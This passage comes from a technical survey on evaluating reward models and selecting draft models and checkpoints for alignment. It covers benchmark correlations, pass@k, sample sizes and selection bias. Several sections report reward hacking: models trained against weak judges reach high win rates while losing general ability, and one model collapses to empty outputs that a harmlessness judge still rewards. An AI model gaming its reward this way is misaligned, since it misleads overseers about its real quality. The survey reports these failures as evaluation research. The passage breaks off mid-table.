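The Tulu model scored 54.1 before PPO. Training it with the reward model that had the highest benchmark score hardly improved it, even though that reward model was also the best at choosing responses. A reward model that scored 23 points lower improved it by 6 points, apparently because it was built on the same model it was used to train. Reward models trained on unrelated prompts also did worse. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

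This suggests that a reward model can be good at picking from finished responses but poor at guiding training. SSS doesn't train the target, but it changes the probability of every token, so it isn't clear which of these two results applies better to it. The results also don't show that a draft should come from the target's own family, because a reward head and a draft's implicit reward work differently.

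Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank text from the models they are built on slightly higher than other reward models do. The evaluator for SSS is built on Llama-7B, so it might score Llama-3-8B's text a little too high. This is another reason not to compare gold rewards between the Llama and OPT targets.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Razin, Wang and others, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which found that the variance of a reward model's scores on a language model's own responses also affects training. Reinforcement learning makes responses more or less likely according to how their rewards compare with the average. If a reward model ranks ten responses perfectly but gives them all nearly the same score, every reward is close to the average and the training signal is weak.

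More recent benchmarks break accuracy down further. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests six kinds of preference separately and reports that its scores correlate strongly with the quality of the language models trained using the reward models. Zhou and Li warn that a reward model can compare pairs well and still be poor at finding the best of several responses, but their tests of these two abilities ranked the 11 models in their main comparison in the same order.

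### Testing reward models with human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to real use. Nine reward models each labeled responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to the same 8,000 prompts. Frick and colleagues used each set of labels to tune a copy of that model with DPO, then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous responses. They collected 12,190 votes, some on three untuned models included for comparison.

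Among these nine strong reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the resulting human ratings, while scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively. With so few models, though, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and types of prompt to find the best predictor, so its high correlation may be partly due to chance.

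Four of the nine copies scored slightly lower than the model they started from, although the differences were within the margin of error. The best copy scored 38 points higher than the starting model, which on the usual rating scale means winning about 55% of comparisons against it. So even a full round of tuning with a well-regarded reward model can produce an effect so small that it takes hundreds of votes to detect.

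The same paper reports better results for reward models used only as evaluators. The 70-billion-parameter reward model Athene matched voters' preferences in 66.6% of individual comparisons, but the ranking of 20 language models based on its combined judgments had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from human votes. Many of an evaluator's errors on individual responses cancel out in an average over thousands of them. This is the strongest argument for gold reward, which is also an average.

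However, the 20 models ranged from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o, so many of the differences between them were large. Checkpoints of one draft model differ much less. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that favors one system on every prompt. How well a reward model ranked the 20 models had almost no correlation with how well it worked for tuning.

### Win rates can rise while general abilities fall

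*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether selecting the most informative pairs helps when tuning small models with online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new responses during training and a judge labels them. Selection mostly didn't help, and each update took 20 times as long as with random pairs. The paper also tracks the win rate against the SFT model, according to the judge used in each experiment, and the average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of general ability.

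The next table gives results for harmlessness training with random pairs, averaged over three runs. DeBERTa is a small, older reward model, and Skywork is a stronger one with 8 billion parameters.

| Judge | Model | Win rate | Change in benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | −5.3 |
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | −11.5 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | +1.2 |
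| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | +0.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | +0.1 |

The highest win rate in the table came with a clear loss of ability. Across the Llama runs with DeBERTa, the change in accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 points, so some runs collapsed and others didn't. After one collapse, the model was asked what naphthalene does and replied with a remark about an election.

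Factors other than the judge also mattered. When Oh and colleagues trained the same Llama model for helpfulness with DeBERTa as the judge, it won 96.1% of comparisons and its benchmark accuracy rose by 2.2 points. A high win rate from a weak judge can therefore accompany either a gain or a loss in benchmark accuracy.

The most extreme case was a run with Gemma-2B and Beaver-7B, a reward model chosen as a safety-specific judge. Responses averaged 206 characters at the start and 4 after 300 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Empty responses may have scored so well because the training was for harmlessness and they contain nothing harmful.

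The SSS drafts had less opportunity to exploit their evaluator, because they were trained on a fixed set of human labels instead of the evaluator's scores for their own text. But developers can create similar pressure by choosing training settings according to gold reward. Suppose 20 equally good settings are each scored on 300 prompts, with a standard deviation of 3 as before. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 mean scores will be about 0.3 too high on average. It is unclear whether this affected the SSS results, because the measure used in the grid search is unknown.

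### Length and disagreement between judges

Length is the best-known feature that evaluators mistake for quality. Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers that are far too long. They had seen this problem in other experiments with the same kind of model.

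Frick and colleagues tested a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judges responses by length alone, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. It averaged 46%, slightly worse than guessing, and only 31% on programming problems, so an evaluator that favors length would often have picked the wrong program.

Extra length can't explain the gains from SSS, because the untuned target's responses always reached the 128-token limit. SSS could only have shortened them, though Gemma's empty responses show that some evaluators reward shorter responses too.

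Judges built on the same model can also disagree widely. In Frick and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 picked the correct solution to a math problem 86% of the time with one set of instructions and 63% with another. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model was close to chance on programming (49%), while an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained to resist common biases reached 74%. A large or well-known evaluator may therefore be unreliable for a particular task.

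Agreement with people also has a limit. The most accurate judge in the same study, an ensemble of language models, matched individual voters' choices only 68.6% of the time. The mismatches come partly from error and partly from disagreement among people.

### What human ratings and checkable answers add

Human ratings avoid mistakes that a draft and an evaluator both learned from the same dataset. New raters see the responses themselves, including any odd patterns that the evaluator has learned not to penalize. But style can sway them. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena ratings for style, accuracy on human preferences predicted the ratings slightly less well, while accuracy on problems with checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

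Judging a response depends much less on taste when its answer can be checked, as with math problems or programs that have tests. Frick and colleagues used such problems to plot the quality of the response a reward model selected as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32. On programming problems, many reward models eventually selected worse programs as the number of candidates increased. This is the same over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured, but with a test of correctness instead of a gold reward model.

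Checkable problems could show whether SSS's steering damages the target's abilities, since gold reward on HH-RLHF prompts might not detect such damage. They can't replace preference judgments, because courtesy and the way a model refuses a dangerous request can't be checked against an answer key. In Frick and colleagues' study, accuracy on human preferences was the better overall predictor of how much people liked the tuned models.

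## Does the checkpoint that scores best before alignment stay best after it?

A team that can train the large model itself doesn't need a draft model, but it faces a similar choice about which saved version of the large model, or checkpoint, to train. The checkpoint that scores highest before alignment often doesn't score highest after it. A checkpoint's success within many attempts usually predicts its final result better than its success on a single attempt, but this measure has failed in some experiments. Nearly all of this evidence comes from math, code and puzzles with checkable answers, so it applies only loosely to human preferences.

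### A high score can leave little room to improve

A checkpoint's final score is the sum of its current score and its gain from further training, which can vary independently. Most of the studies below use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training compares each mark with the group's average. If every answer in a group gets the same mark, the group therefore provides no training signal.

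Suppose checkpoint A always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, while checkpoint B solves each problem 30% of the time. A scores 50% and B scores 30%. But GRPO can't improve A, because A's sampled answers to each problem are either all right or all wrong. With groups of eight answers per problem, about 94% of B's groups contain both right and wrong answers, and B could in principle rise to 100%.

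A measure called pass@k can detect this difference. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A's pass@64 is still 50%, while B's is almost 100%. To estimate pass@k, researchers generate n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over the problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong.

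*The Coverage Principle* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to look beyond a checkpoint's current score. It shows that best-of-N and later training can succeed only if the model gives enough probability to high-quality responses, and that the model's average loss on text can be a poor guide to whether it does.

### Better SFT scores, worse final results

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether better scores after SFT lead to better scores after reinforcement learning. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on worked solutions to math problems, then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, and measured accuracy on seven math benchmarks. Some experiments varied the number of solutions and how many times the model was trained on each one. Others kept the training procedure fixed and varied which solutions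 were used, such as the shortest, the longest or a random selection. The project took more than a million GPU-hours.

SFT scores and final scores often diverged:

- Mistral's SFT score kept improving for up to four passes over the same data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two.
- In one comparison on Llama, SFT on varied solutions without repetition gave a score about 5 points lower than SFT on fewer, repeated ones. After reinforcement learning it was about 6 points higher.
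- Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores faster than training on random ones, but led to lower final scores.
- Repeated SFT made Qwen3 much more accurate at first, yet its final score was lower than when reinforcement learning started from the base model.

In most experiments, training twice on half the data gave better results than training once on all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning.

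Kang and colleagues proposed two better predictors, pass@64 and the loss on held-out solutions, which rises when a model starts to memorize its training data. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the checkpoints' final scores.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and repetition | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
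| Amount of data and repetition | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of solutions | Llama | 0.69 | not usable | 0.94 |
| Choice of solutions | Mistral | 0.70 | not usable | 0.98 |

Pass@1 was a fair guide, but pass@64 and held-out loss were clearly better. They improved on pass@1 most in predicting Mistral's actual final scores when the amount of data and repetition varied. There, a line fitted to half of the checkpoints explained 29% of the variation among the rest using pass@1, 57% using pass@64 and 79% using held-out loss.

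Held-out loss, a likelihood measure, can be useful for detecting overfitting to a particular dataset. It doesn't work for comparing checkpoints trained on different datasets, since a checkpoint may have a higher loss only because its training solutions looked different from the held-out ones.

Each row of the table is based on only 10 to 17 checkpoints. Each final score was also the best of several evaluations, which favors lucky runs. The table leaves out Qwen3, the model with the most striking failure, because its final scores were too close together for this test.

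### Pass@k can get the order wrong too

In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the SFT loss instead of the data. They had Qwen3-8B write about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles and trained smaller Qwen3 base models on them. Besides the standard loss, they tried versions that count only tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, or only those to which it assigns low probability, and versions that limit drift from the base model. They then gave every checkpoint the same GRPO training. The next table gives some of the results in percent.

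| SFT loss | 1.7B: pass@1 before | 1.7B: pass@128 before | 1.7B: pass@1 after | 4B: pass@1 before | 4B: pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.5 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 42.5 |
| Likely tokens only | 20.0 | 56.3 | 10.0 | 33.8 | 58.8 |
| Unlikely tokens only | 10.0 | 47.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 26.3 |
| Less weight on unlikely tokens | 8.8 | 55.0 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 36.4 |

On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, standard SFT had the lowest pass@128 of the four but the highest final score. Across all nine checkpoints with a reported pass@128, the rank correlation between pass@128 and final pass@1 is −0.47, so checkpoints with a higher pass@128 tended to have a lower final pass@1.

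That figure needs caution. Two of the nine checkpoints, including the standard SFT one, have a lower pass@128 than pass@8, which is impossible if both come from the same answers, since extra attempts can't remove a success. Without those two checkpoints, the correlation is 0.06, which is close to zero. The scores are nearly all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 test puzzles and a standard error of about 5 points for a score of 30%. The study is therefore good evidence that pass@k can fail to predict performance after alignment, but weak evidence that a higher pass@k predicts worse performance.

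The same table shows that a team choosing its SFT method by testing on a small model would have rejected one of the best options for a larger one. Training on likely tokens only was among the worst choices for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy halved during GRPO, but it ranked second of eight for the 4-billion-parameter model.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversals to a mismatch between the two stages, since SFT trains the model on solutions another model wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own. Learning a step helps little if the model would rarely continue from it as the original solution did. Their method, PEAR, weights each token's loss by how likely the model is to write the rest of the solution, relative to the model that wrote it. After GRPO, average math accuracy was 4 to 25 points higher with PEAR than with standard SFT across four models.

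*RL Starts before RL* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner case, comparing three starting points for reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. The first was the unchanged model, the second had SFT on a larger model's solutions, and the third had on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own answers and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token.

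| Starting point | Average score before | Average score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36.5 | 51.9 | 15.4 |
| SFT | 37.8 | 47.5 | 9.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 | 22.2 |

The SFT model scored highest before alignment and lowest after it. Pass@64 couldn't have been used to predict the best model either, because it was 80.4% for the unchanged model and 80.0% for the distilled one, which ended up doing better on all eight benchmarks.

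### When base performance does predict the result

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found a much more regular pattern. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) to checkpoints saved along the way. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had a higher pass@k after it, on both grade-school math problems and harder competition problems. Reinforcement learning helped even after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising accuracy on the grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%.

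However, a checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning predicted its final score better than it predicted its gain. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same data scored higher than the smaller model on the competition problems both before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't improve more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain.

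Before about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the random seed could also determine whether reinforcement learning from a given checkpoint succeeded or failed, so no measurement of the checkpoint could have predicted which runs would succeed. The main results include only the successful runs.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asked whether a model's separate skills predict what reinforcement learning can teach it. The tasks used two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit, modulo 10. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Qu trained three small models on different mixtures of single operations and full sequences, then applied GRPO.

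After training on single operations alone, all three models performed both operations almost perfectly but solved none of the test sequences in 64 attempts. GRPO then raised Gemma-3-1B to 48% but did not improve the two Qwen models. Before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, so it had a few successes to build on even though it had solved none of the test problems.

After training on 100 worked sequences, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of test problems on the first attempt, and GRPO raised this to 45%. After training on 300, it solved 75%, and GRPO raised this to 99%. The second checkpoint finished higher but gained less because it had less room to improve.

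For one pair of checkpoints, pass@64 was a better guide than accuracy (pass@1) to performance after GRPO. Two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.5% and 4.6% on pass@1 but 9.3% and 7.3% on pass@64. After GRPO, the first reached 40% and the second 31%. The first had also failed almost every isolated test of the second operation, so a skills test would have picked the wrong checkpoint. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that measuring separate skills is better than measuring full solutions.

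### What could reconcile these results

Much of the disagreement may come from how much the checkpoints differed before alignment. If their scores before alignment differ widely and their gains from it are similar, the ranking will stay the same. In the pretraining study, the checkpoints ranged from barely able to do arithmetic problems to fairly competent, so any reasonable measure of ability would have helped predict the later ranking. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the starting scores were within 1.3 points while the gains differed by more than 12, so the gains determined the final ranking.

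The cause of the differences between checkpoints also matters. More pretraining improves a model in many ways. Repeated SFT can raise accuracy by making a model repeat the same few solutions, but pass@64 and held-out loss can detect this repetition. A new SFT loss can change which solutions a model tries and how easily training can alter them, and neither metric measures those changes directly.

Pass@k also becomes less informative once k is large enough that most problems are solved at least once. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it within 64 attempts, and one that solves it on half of attempts is almost certain to. Yet only 34% of the first model's groups of eight attempts would contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 99% of the second's.

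Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that when a model's success rate is below 8.3%, most groups of eight samples are entirely wrong. They tested two coding models after different amounts of SFT. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, more SFT raised pass@1 from 15% to 19% but lowered the best pass@10 reached during GRPO from 81% to 48%. Pass@64 had been about 90% or higher at every stage. The most heavily trained checkpoint's success rate fell to 2% during one GRPO run, and at that rate about 85% of its groups would give it nothing to learn from. A DeepSeek model started above the threshold, with success rates of 35% to 41%, and its checkpoints all finished with similar scores.

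The Qwen reversal looks smaller in a final test with more samples, where pass@10 was 60% for the least trained checkpoint and 55% for the most heavily trained. Empty groups can't explain every failure of pass@k. Dong and colleagues estimated that 54% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers whether the model was distilled or unchanged, yet the distilled model gained much more. They suspect that its probabilities for less likely tokens had moved closer to the larger model's, while it kept enough variety for reinforcement learning to work with.

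### How much carries over to preferences and drafts

Room to improve also matters in preference tuning. Under the standard formula, the aligned model depends on the starting checkpoint and on β. Suppose checkpoints A and B from the earlier example receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ideal tuning leaves A at 50% at any β, because tuning can't raise a probability of zero. B reaches 41% with β = 2, 54% with β = 1 and almost 100% with β = 0.1. As tuning gets stronger (lower β), a checkpoint's current score therefore matters less and its success within many attempts matters more.

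DPO doesn't have the problem of empty groups because it learns from existing pairs instead of the model's own attempts. Kang and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for DPO. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, found that starting DPO after five passes of SFT instead of one improved the main score by a relative 34.9%. More SFT may therefore help DPO where it would hurt GRPO, although this is one task, and its answers can also be checked.

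Preferences have no obvious equivalent of pass@k, since a response to an everyday request isn't simply right or wrong. One could have a reward model score 64 responses and record the highest score, but that score would be prone to the same over-optimization as best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues got better results with PEAR on instruction-following tests, but they leave learned reward models to future work.

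When a draft steers a target model, the room to improve is mainly in the target, so the draft's own pass@k doesn't measure it. None of these studies trained one model and measured the effect on another, so we can't tell from them which draft checkpoint would steer best. But they are another reason to be wary of choosing a checkpoint by its score before DPO, besides the mismatch in Li and colleagues' comparison of nine drafts.

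## What can a practitioner rely on when choosing a model?

Practitioners can choose a draft most reliably by comparing how well the combined system and the target alone write on new prompts. Quicker measures can expose a faulty draft, but a good result on them isn't a reason to choose one. If no draft clearly improves on the target, best-of-N or tuning the target may work better.

### A selection procedure

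The following procedure combines practices that researchers have mostly tested separately, and on other kinds of models.

1. Fix the intended use. Before comparing drafts, write down the target, the decoding rule, the temperature, the length limit and the kinds of prompts that matter.
2. Generate responses from the combined system with every candidate draft, on prompts that played no part in training. Include the target alone.
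3. Score the responses with an evaluator trained on different data from the drafts, since a shared dataset can give both the same biases.
4. Compare drafts at similar KL divergence from the target and similar response length.
5. Check the finalists with a second evaluator and a sample of human judgments.

Generating text from the combined system matters most, because a draft's own text doesn't show how its preference shift changes the target's output. Results from related problems also support testing the system people will use. *AdaTutor* (2026), a paper on training models as tutors, compared saved checkpoints by running complete five-turn tutoring sessions. The checkpoint with the best results reached 91.92% accuracy on math problems, while the one with the lowest validation loss reached 88.55%. Both figures come from the problems used to choose the checkpoint, so the true gap is probably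 smaller.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing checkpoints on one set of questions and testing them on another. Over 75 SFT runs, most of them on math, choosing the checkpoint that gave the highest likelihood to held-out answers gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than keeping the last one. In the 60 math runs with complete records, choosing by the accuracy of generated answers beat choosing by likelihood by 0.71 points, but was about level with keeping the last checkpoint (+0.01). A selection method should therefore have to beat a simple default. For drafts, the default could be the last DPO checkpoint, and any draft worth using must also beat the target alone.

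The test should include a comparison whose true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model. With a draft model, comparing standard speculative sampling with sampling from the target alone serves the same purpose and also tests the decoding code. In Li and colleagues' experiments, these two differed by up to 1.21 points of gold reward, which would have been a reason to look for a fault before comparing drafts.

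Comparing drafts at the same KL divergence prevents one from winning only because its preference shift is larger. A practitioner can do this by raising the ratio of tuned to SFT draft probabilities to a power, running each finalist with a few different powers, and comparing the scores where the divergences are about equal.

A practitioner can adjust for length by fitting a line to the differences in score and length between two systems, then reading off the predicted score difference at equal length. If a draft model gains 0.3 points but its responses are 20 tokens longer, and each extra token is associated with 0.01 points, length may account for 0.2 points, or two-thirds of the gain. The extra length may also be useful, so this adjustment is better used as a warning than as the final score.

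Human judgments are too expensive to use for detecting small differences between models. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% power takes about 200 comparisons, and detecting 55% takes about 780. A sample of 200 can still show that an evaluator is badly wrong, especially if the raters also describe what they dislike.

### Using cheaper measures to reject drafts

Each cheaper measure can detect a particular kind of failure.

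| Measure | What it can detect | Reason to reject a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, seconds per response | High cost | Generation is too slow for the intended use |
| Likelihood of ordinary text | Lost fluency | Far below the SFT draft's |
| Top-k entropy and probability | Overtraining within a run | The warning signs that Shi and colleagues describe |
| Implicit reward accuracy on training pairs | Bugs in tuning | Close to 50% or below |
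| Size of the preference shift | A draft that can't steer | Close to zero |
| Ability benchmarks for the combined system | Lost abilities | Clearly below the target alone |

Implicit reward accuracy helps find bugs because DPO trains directly on the difference it measures. If someone has swapped the chosen and rejected labels, accuracy against the correct labels will usually fall below 50%. The metric can also reveal a wrong prompt format or a tuned model loaded in place of its reference.

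Some researchers also use implicit reward accuracy to choose checkpoints. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) selects the checkpoint with the largest share of held-out pairs in which training raised the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, after correcting for length. But this accuracy tracked win rate poorly among models of the same size, so there is little reason to expect it to identify the draft that best steers the large model.

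Practitioners need to run ability benchmarks on the combined system, since a draft model can be bad at math without harming a target model that is good at it. These benchmarks matter most when the evaluator is weak, as in the runs where Oh and colleagues saw high win rates alongside lost abilities.

It is better to use these measures only for rejection than to combine them into one score, because a weighted average allows a good result on one measure to make up for a failure on another. Suppose draft A scores 95, 95 and 20 out of 100 for speed, fluency and ability, and draft B scores 65, 70 and 68. With equal weights, A has the higher average (70 against about 68), although it has lost most of the target's abilities.

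The measures also don't track quality consistently. Very low likelihood is a bad sign, but above a certain point higher likelihood can accompany worse text, so no fixed weight is right over the whole range. Several measures may also count the same thing. Three of the five measures in Li and colleagues' comparison are likelihoods that rank each model's versions identically, so an equal average would give likelihood 60% of the weight. Better weights would require data on how well each draft steers, and a team with enough of that data could mostly use it to choose a draft directly.

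The thresholds should be loose because false rejections accumulate across checks. If four independent checks each reject 5% of good drafts, together they reject about 19%.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Two systems being compared should answer the same prompts, so that the analysis can subtract one system's score from the other's on each prompt. Some prompts lead to high or low scores whichever system answers, and subtraction removes that shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons in general because they add precision without new data.

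Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² / (difference to detect)²

If the differences have a standard deviation of 2.0, detecting an average difference of 0.3 takes about 350 prompts (7.85 × 4 / 0.09).

| True difference in gold reward | Prompts needed |
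|---|---|
| 0.5 | 126 |
| 0.3 | 349 |
| 0.2 | 785 |
| 0.1 | 3,140 |

A standard deviation of 2.0 for the score differences may be optimistic. If each system's scores have a standard deviation of 3, the two systems' scores need a correlation of 0.78 to reach that figure. With a correlation of 0.5, the differences have a standard deviation of 3 and the comparison needs about 785 prompts. Without pairing, it needs about 1,570 prompts for each system. A pilot run on 50 prompts gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation of the differences.

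Generating several responses to each prompt also reduces noise, but less efficiently. Suppose half of the variance of 4 comes from sampling randomness and half from differences between prompts. Generating four responses per prompt lowers the variance to 2.5 and the number of prompts needed to about 220, but each system then has to write about 870 responses instead of 350. This is worthwhile mainly when suitable prompts are scarce. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model being tested.

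Related prompts, such as several from one conversation in a preference dataset, contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, accounts for them by resampling whole groups.

The bootstrap uses resampling to estimate how much a result would change with a different sample of prompts. The next table gives invented scores for two systems on five prompts.

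| Prompt | System A | System B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

A paired bootstrap draws five prompts at random, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. Drawing prompts 1, 2, 3, 3 and 5 gives 1.0, and drawing 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 gives 0. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the averages run from −0.3 to 1.6, which is the 95% confidence interval. It includes zero, so five prompts are too few to show that B is better. With 350 prompts, the same average difference of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2.0, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.8.

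Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average because the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives nearly the same interval. The bootstrap is more useful for results whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a median or a length-adjusted difference.

### The bias from picking the best of many

The draft with the highest score probably owes some of that score to luck. Suppose ten drafts are equally good and each answers 350 prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.0 for the difference between any two. If their errors are independent, the best score will overstate that draft's lead over the target by about 0.12 on average. If none of the ten improves on the target, the chance that at least one looks significantly better at the 5% level can be as high as 22%.

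Chang and colleagues measured this bias by splitting their test questions in half. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other. Almost all of the apparent gain came from choosing and testing the checkpoint on the same questions.

The remedy is to choose a model on one set of prompts and compare it with the target on another. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses 1,000 prompts to choose checkpoints and settings and another 1,000 for the final results. It uses the same simulated judge for training, selection and the final test, though, so the split guards against choosing a model that got lucky on the selection prompts but not against flaws in the judge.

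*PragReST* (2026), a paper on teaching models to understand implied meaning, also fixes its selection rule in advance. It grades all of a model's checkpoints on the same newly generated questions, excluding any that appear in the training data, and keeps the final benchmarks separate. But it selects by the reward used in training, so a checkpoint that exploits that reward could still be chosen.

A practitioner who wants to make claims about several drafts, not just the winner, can use *evalci* to adjust the significance tests for the number of comparisons. A larger selection set also helps. When Chang and colleagues increased theirs from 32 examples to about 310, the checkpoints they chose by generated accuracy scored 0.32 points higher on new math questions. On commonsense questions, going from 32 to 1,024 examples added 0.87 points. Even with the larger sets, neither choice was clearly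 better than the last checkpoint.

### Testing a cheap measure before relying on it

To avoid running the full test on every draft, a team that trains many drafts for the same target can first run it on a few, then check whether a measure that takes less compute would have led to a similar choice. In this invented example, the gain is the combined system's gold reward minus the target's alone.

| Draft | Gain | Rank by measure X | Rank by measure Y |
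|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0.55 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0.40 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0.35 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.10 | 5 | 5 |
| F | −0.20 | 6 | 6 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n), where n is the number of drafts. It is 0.66 for both X and Y, but choosing by X gives draft B, which is 0.05 worse than the best draft, while choosing by Y gives draft D, which is 0.25 worse. A random choice would be 0.30 worse on average. The quality lost, often called regret, is therefore worth reporting alongside the correlation.

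A practitioner can also use a measure that takes little compute to make a shortlist. Fully testing the top two drafts by Y would recover the entire 0.25, because A is one of them. Fully testing the top two or three by X would gain nothing, because A ranks fourth by X and the practitioner would still select B.

With only six drafts, a measure unrelated to quality would reach a correlation of 0.66 or more about 9% of the time, and with three it would rank them perfectly one time in six. The drafts used to test a measure should also differ in the same ways as those the team will choose among later. A measure that separates large drafts from small ones may not help in choosing among checkpoints from one run.

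In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) show that a measure can fail when the validation data changes. They ranked 12 checkpoints from each training run of robot-control models without running the robot, then compared the rankings with success on eight simulated tasks. Validation loss had an average rank correlation of 0.52 with success when the validation data were held-out demonstrations, but −0.47 when they were successful robot runs containing added noise. Their own measure, which ignores small deviations and gives less weight to predictions made after a serious one, had correlations of 0.83 and 0.78 on the same two kinds of data. Robot control is a different problem, but measures used to choose draft models should also be retested on new data.

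For drafts, a promising measure to test uses the target's own responses. The target writes several responses to each prompt, the evaluator scores them once, and each draft then supplies its preference shift for each response. If the combined system multiplies the target's probability for a response by exp(strength × preference shift) and rescales, then at very low strength

change in average gold reward ≈ strength × covariance of gold reward and preference shift

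The covariance is taken over the target's responses to the same prompt. A little steering helps if the covariance is positive and hurts if it is negative. In the earlier example, where the target is equally likely to give a good or a dull response, the covariance is 0.25. A steering strength of 0.1 should therefore raise the chance of a good response from 50% to about 52.5%, which matches the exact calculation.

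For token-by-token steering, the calculation first subtracts the average shift over the target's possible next tokens from each token's shift. This measure avoids testing drafts on mistakes the target never makes, and a new draft only has to process existing text. But the approximation holds only for weak steering, so a team would still have to check it against full results.

### If no draft passes

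The simplest fallback is to lower the steering strength. At zero, the system is just the target model, so a lower strength limits the damage from a poor draft. The exponent γ in SSS is less suitable because it changes only the replacement step. If the covariance above is negative, even weak steering is likely to hurt, and the draft needs retraining.

Another option is to score parts of a response with an explicit reward model. In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a draft model write one reasoning step at a time, and a process reward model scored each step from 0 to 1. They kept steps that scored at least 0.7 and had the target model rewrite the others. Unlike standard speculative sampling, this method isn't designed to reproduce the target's distribution.

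The first four rows of the next table give average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The last row gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an ordinary reward model scored each paragraph.

| Draft and target | Target alone | Reward-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | 71.8 | 72.7 |
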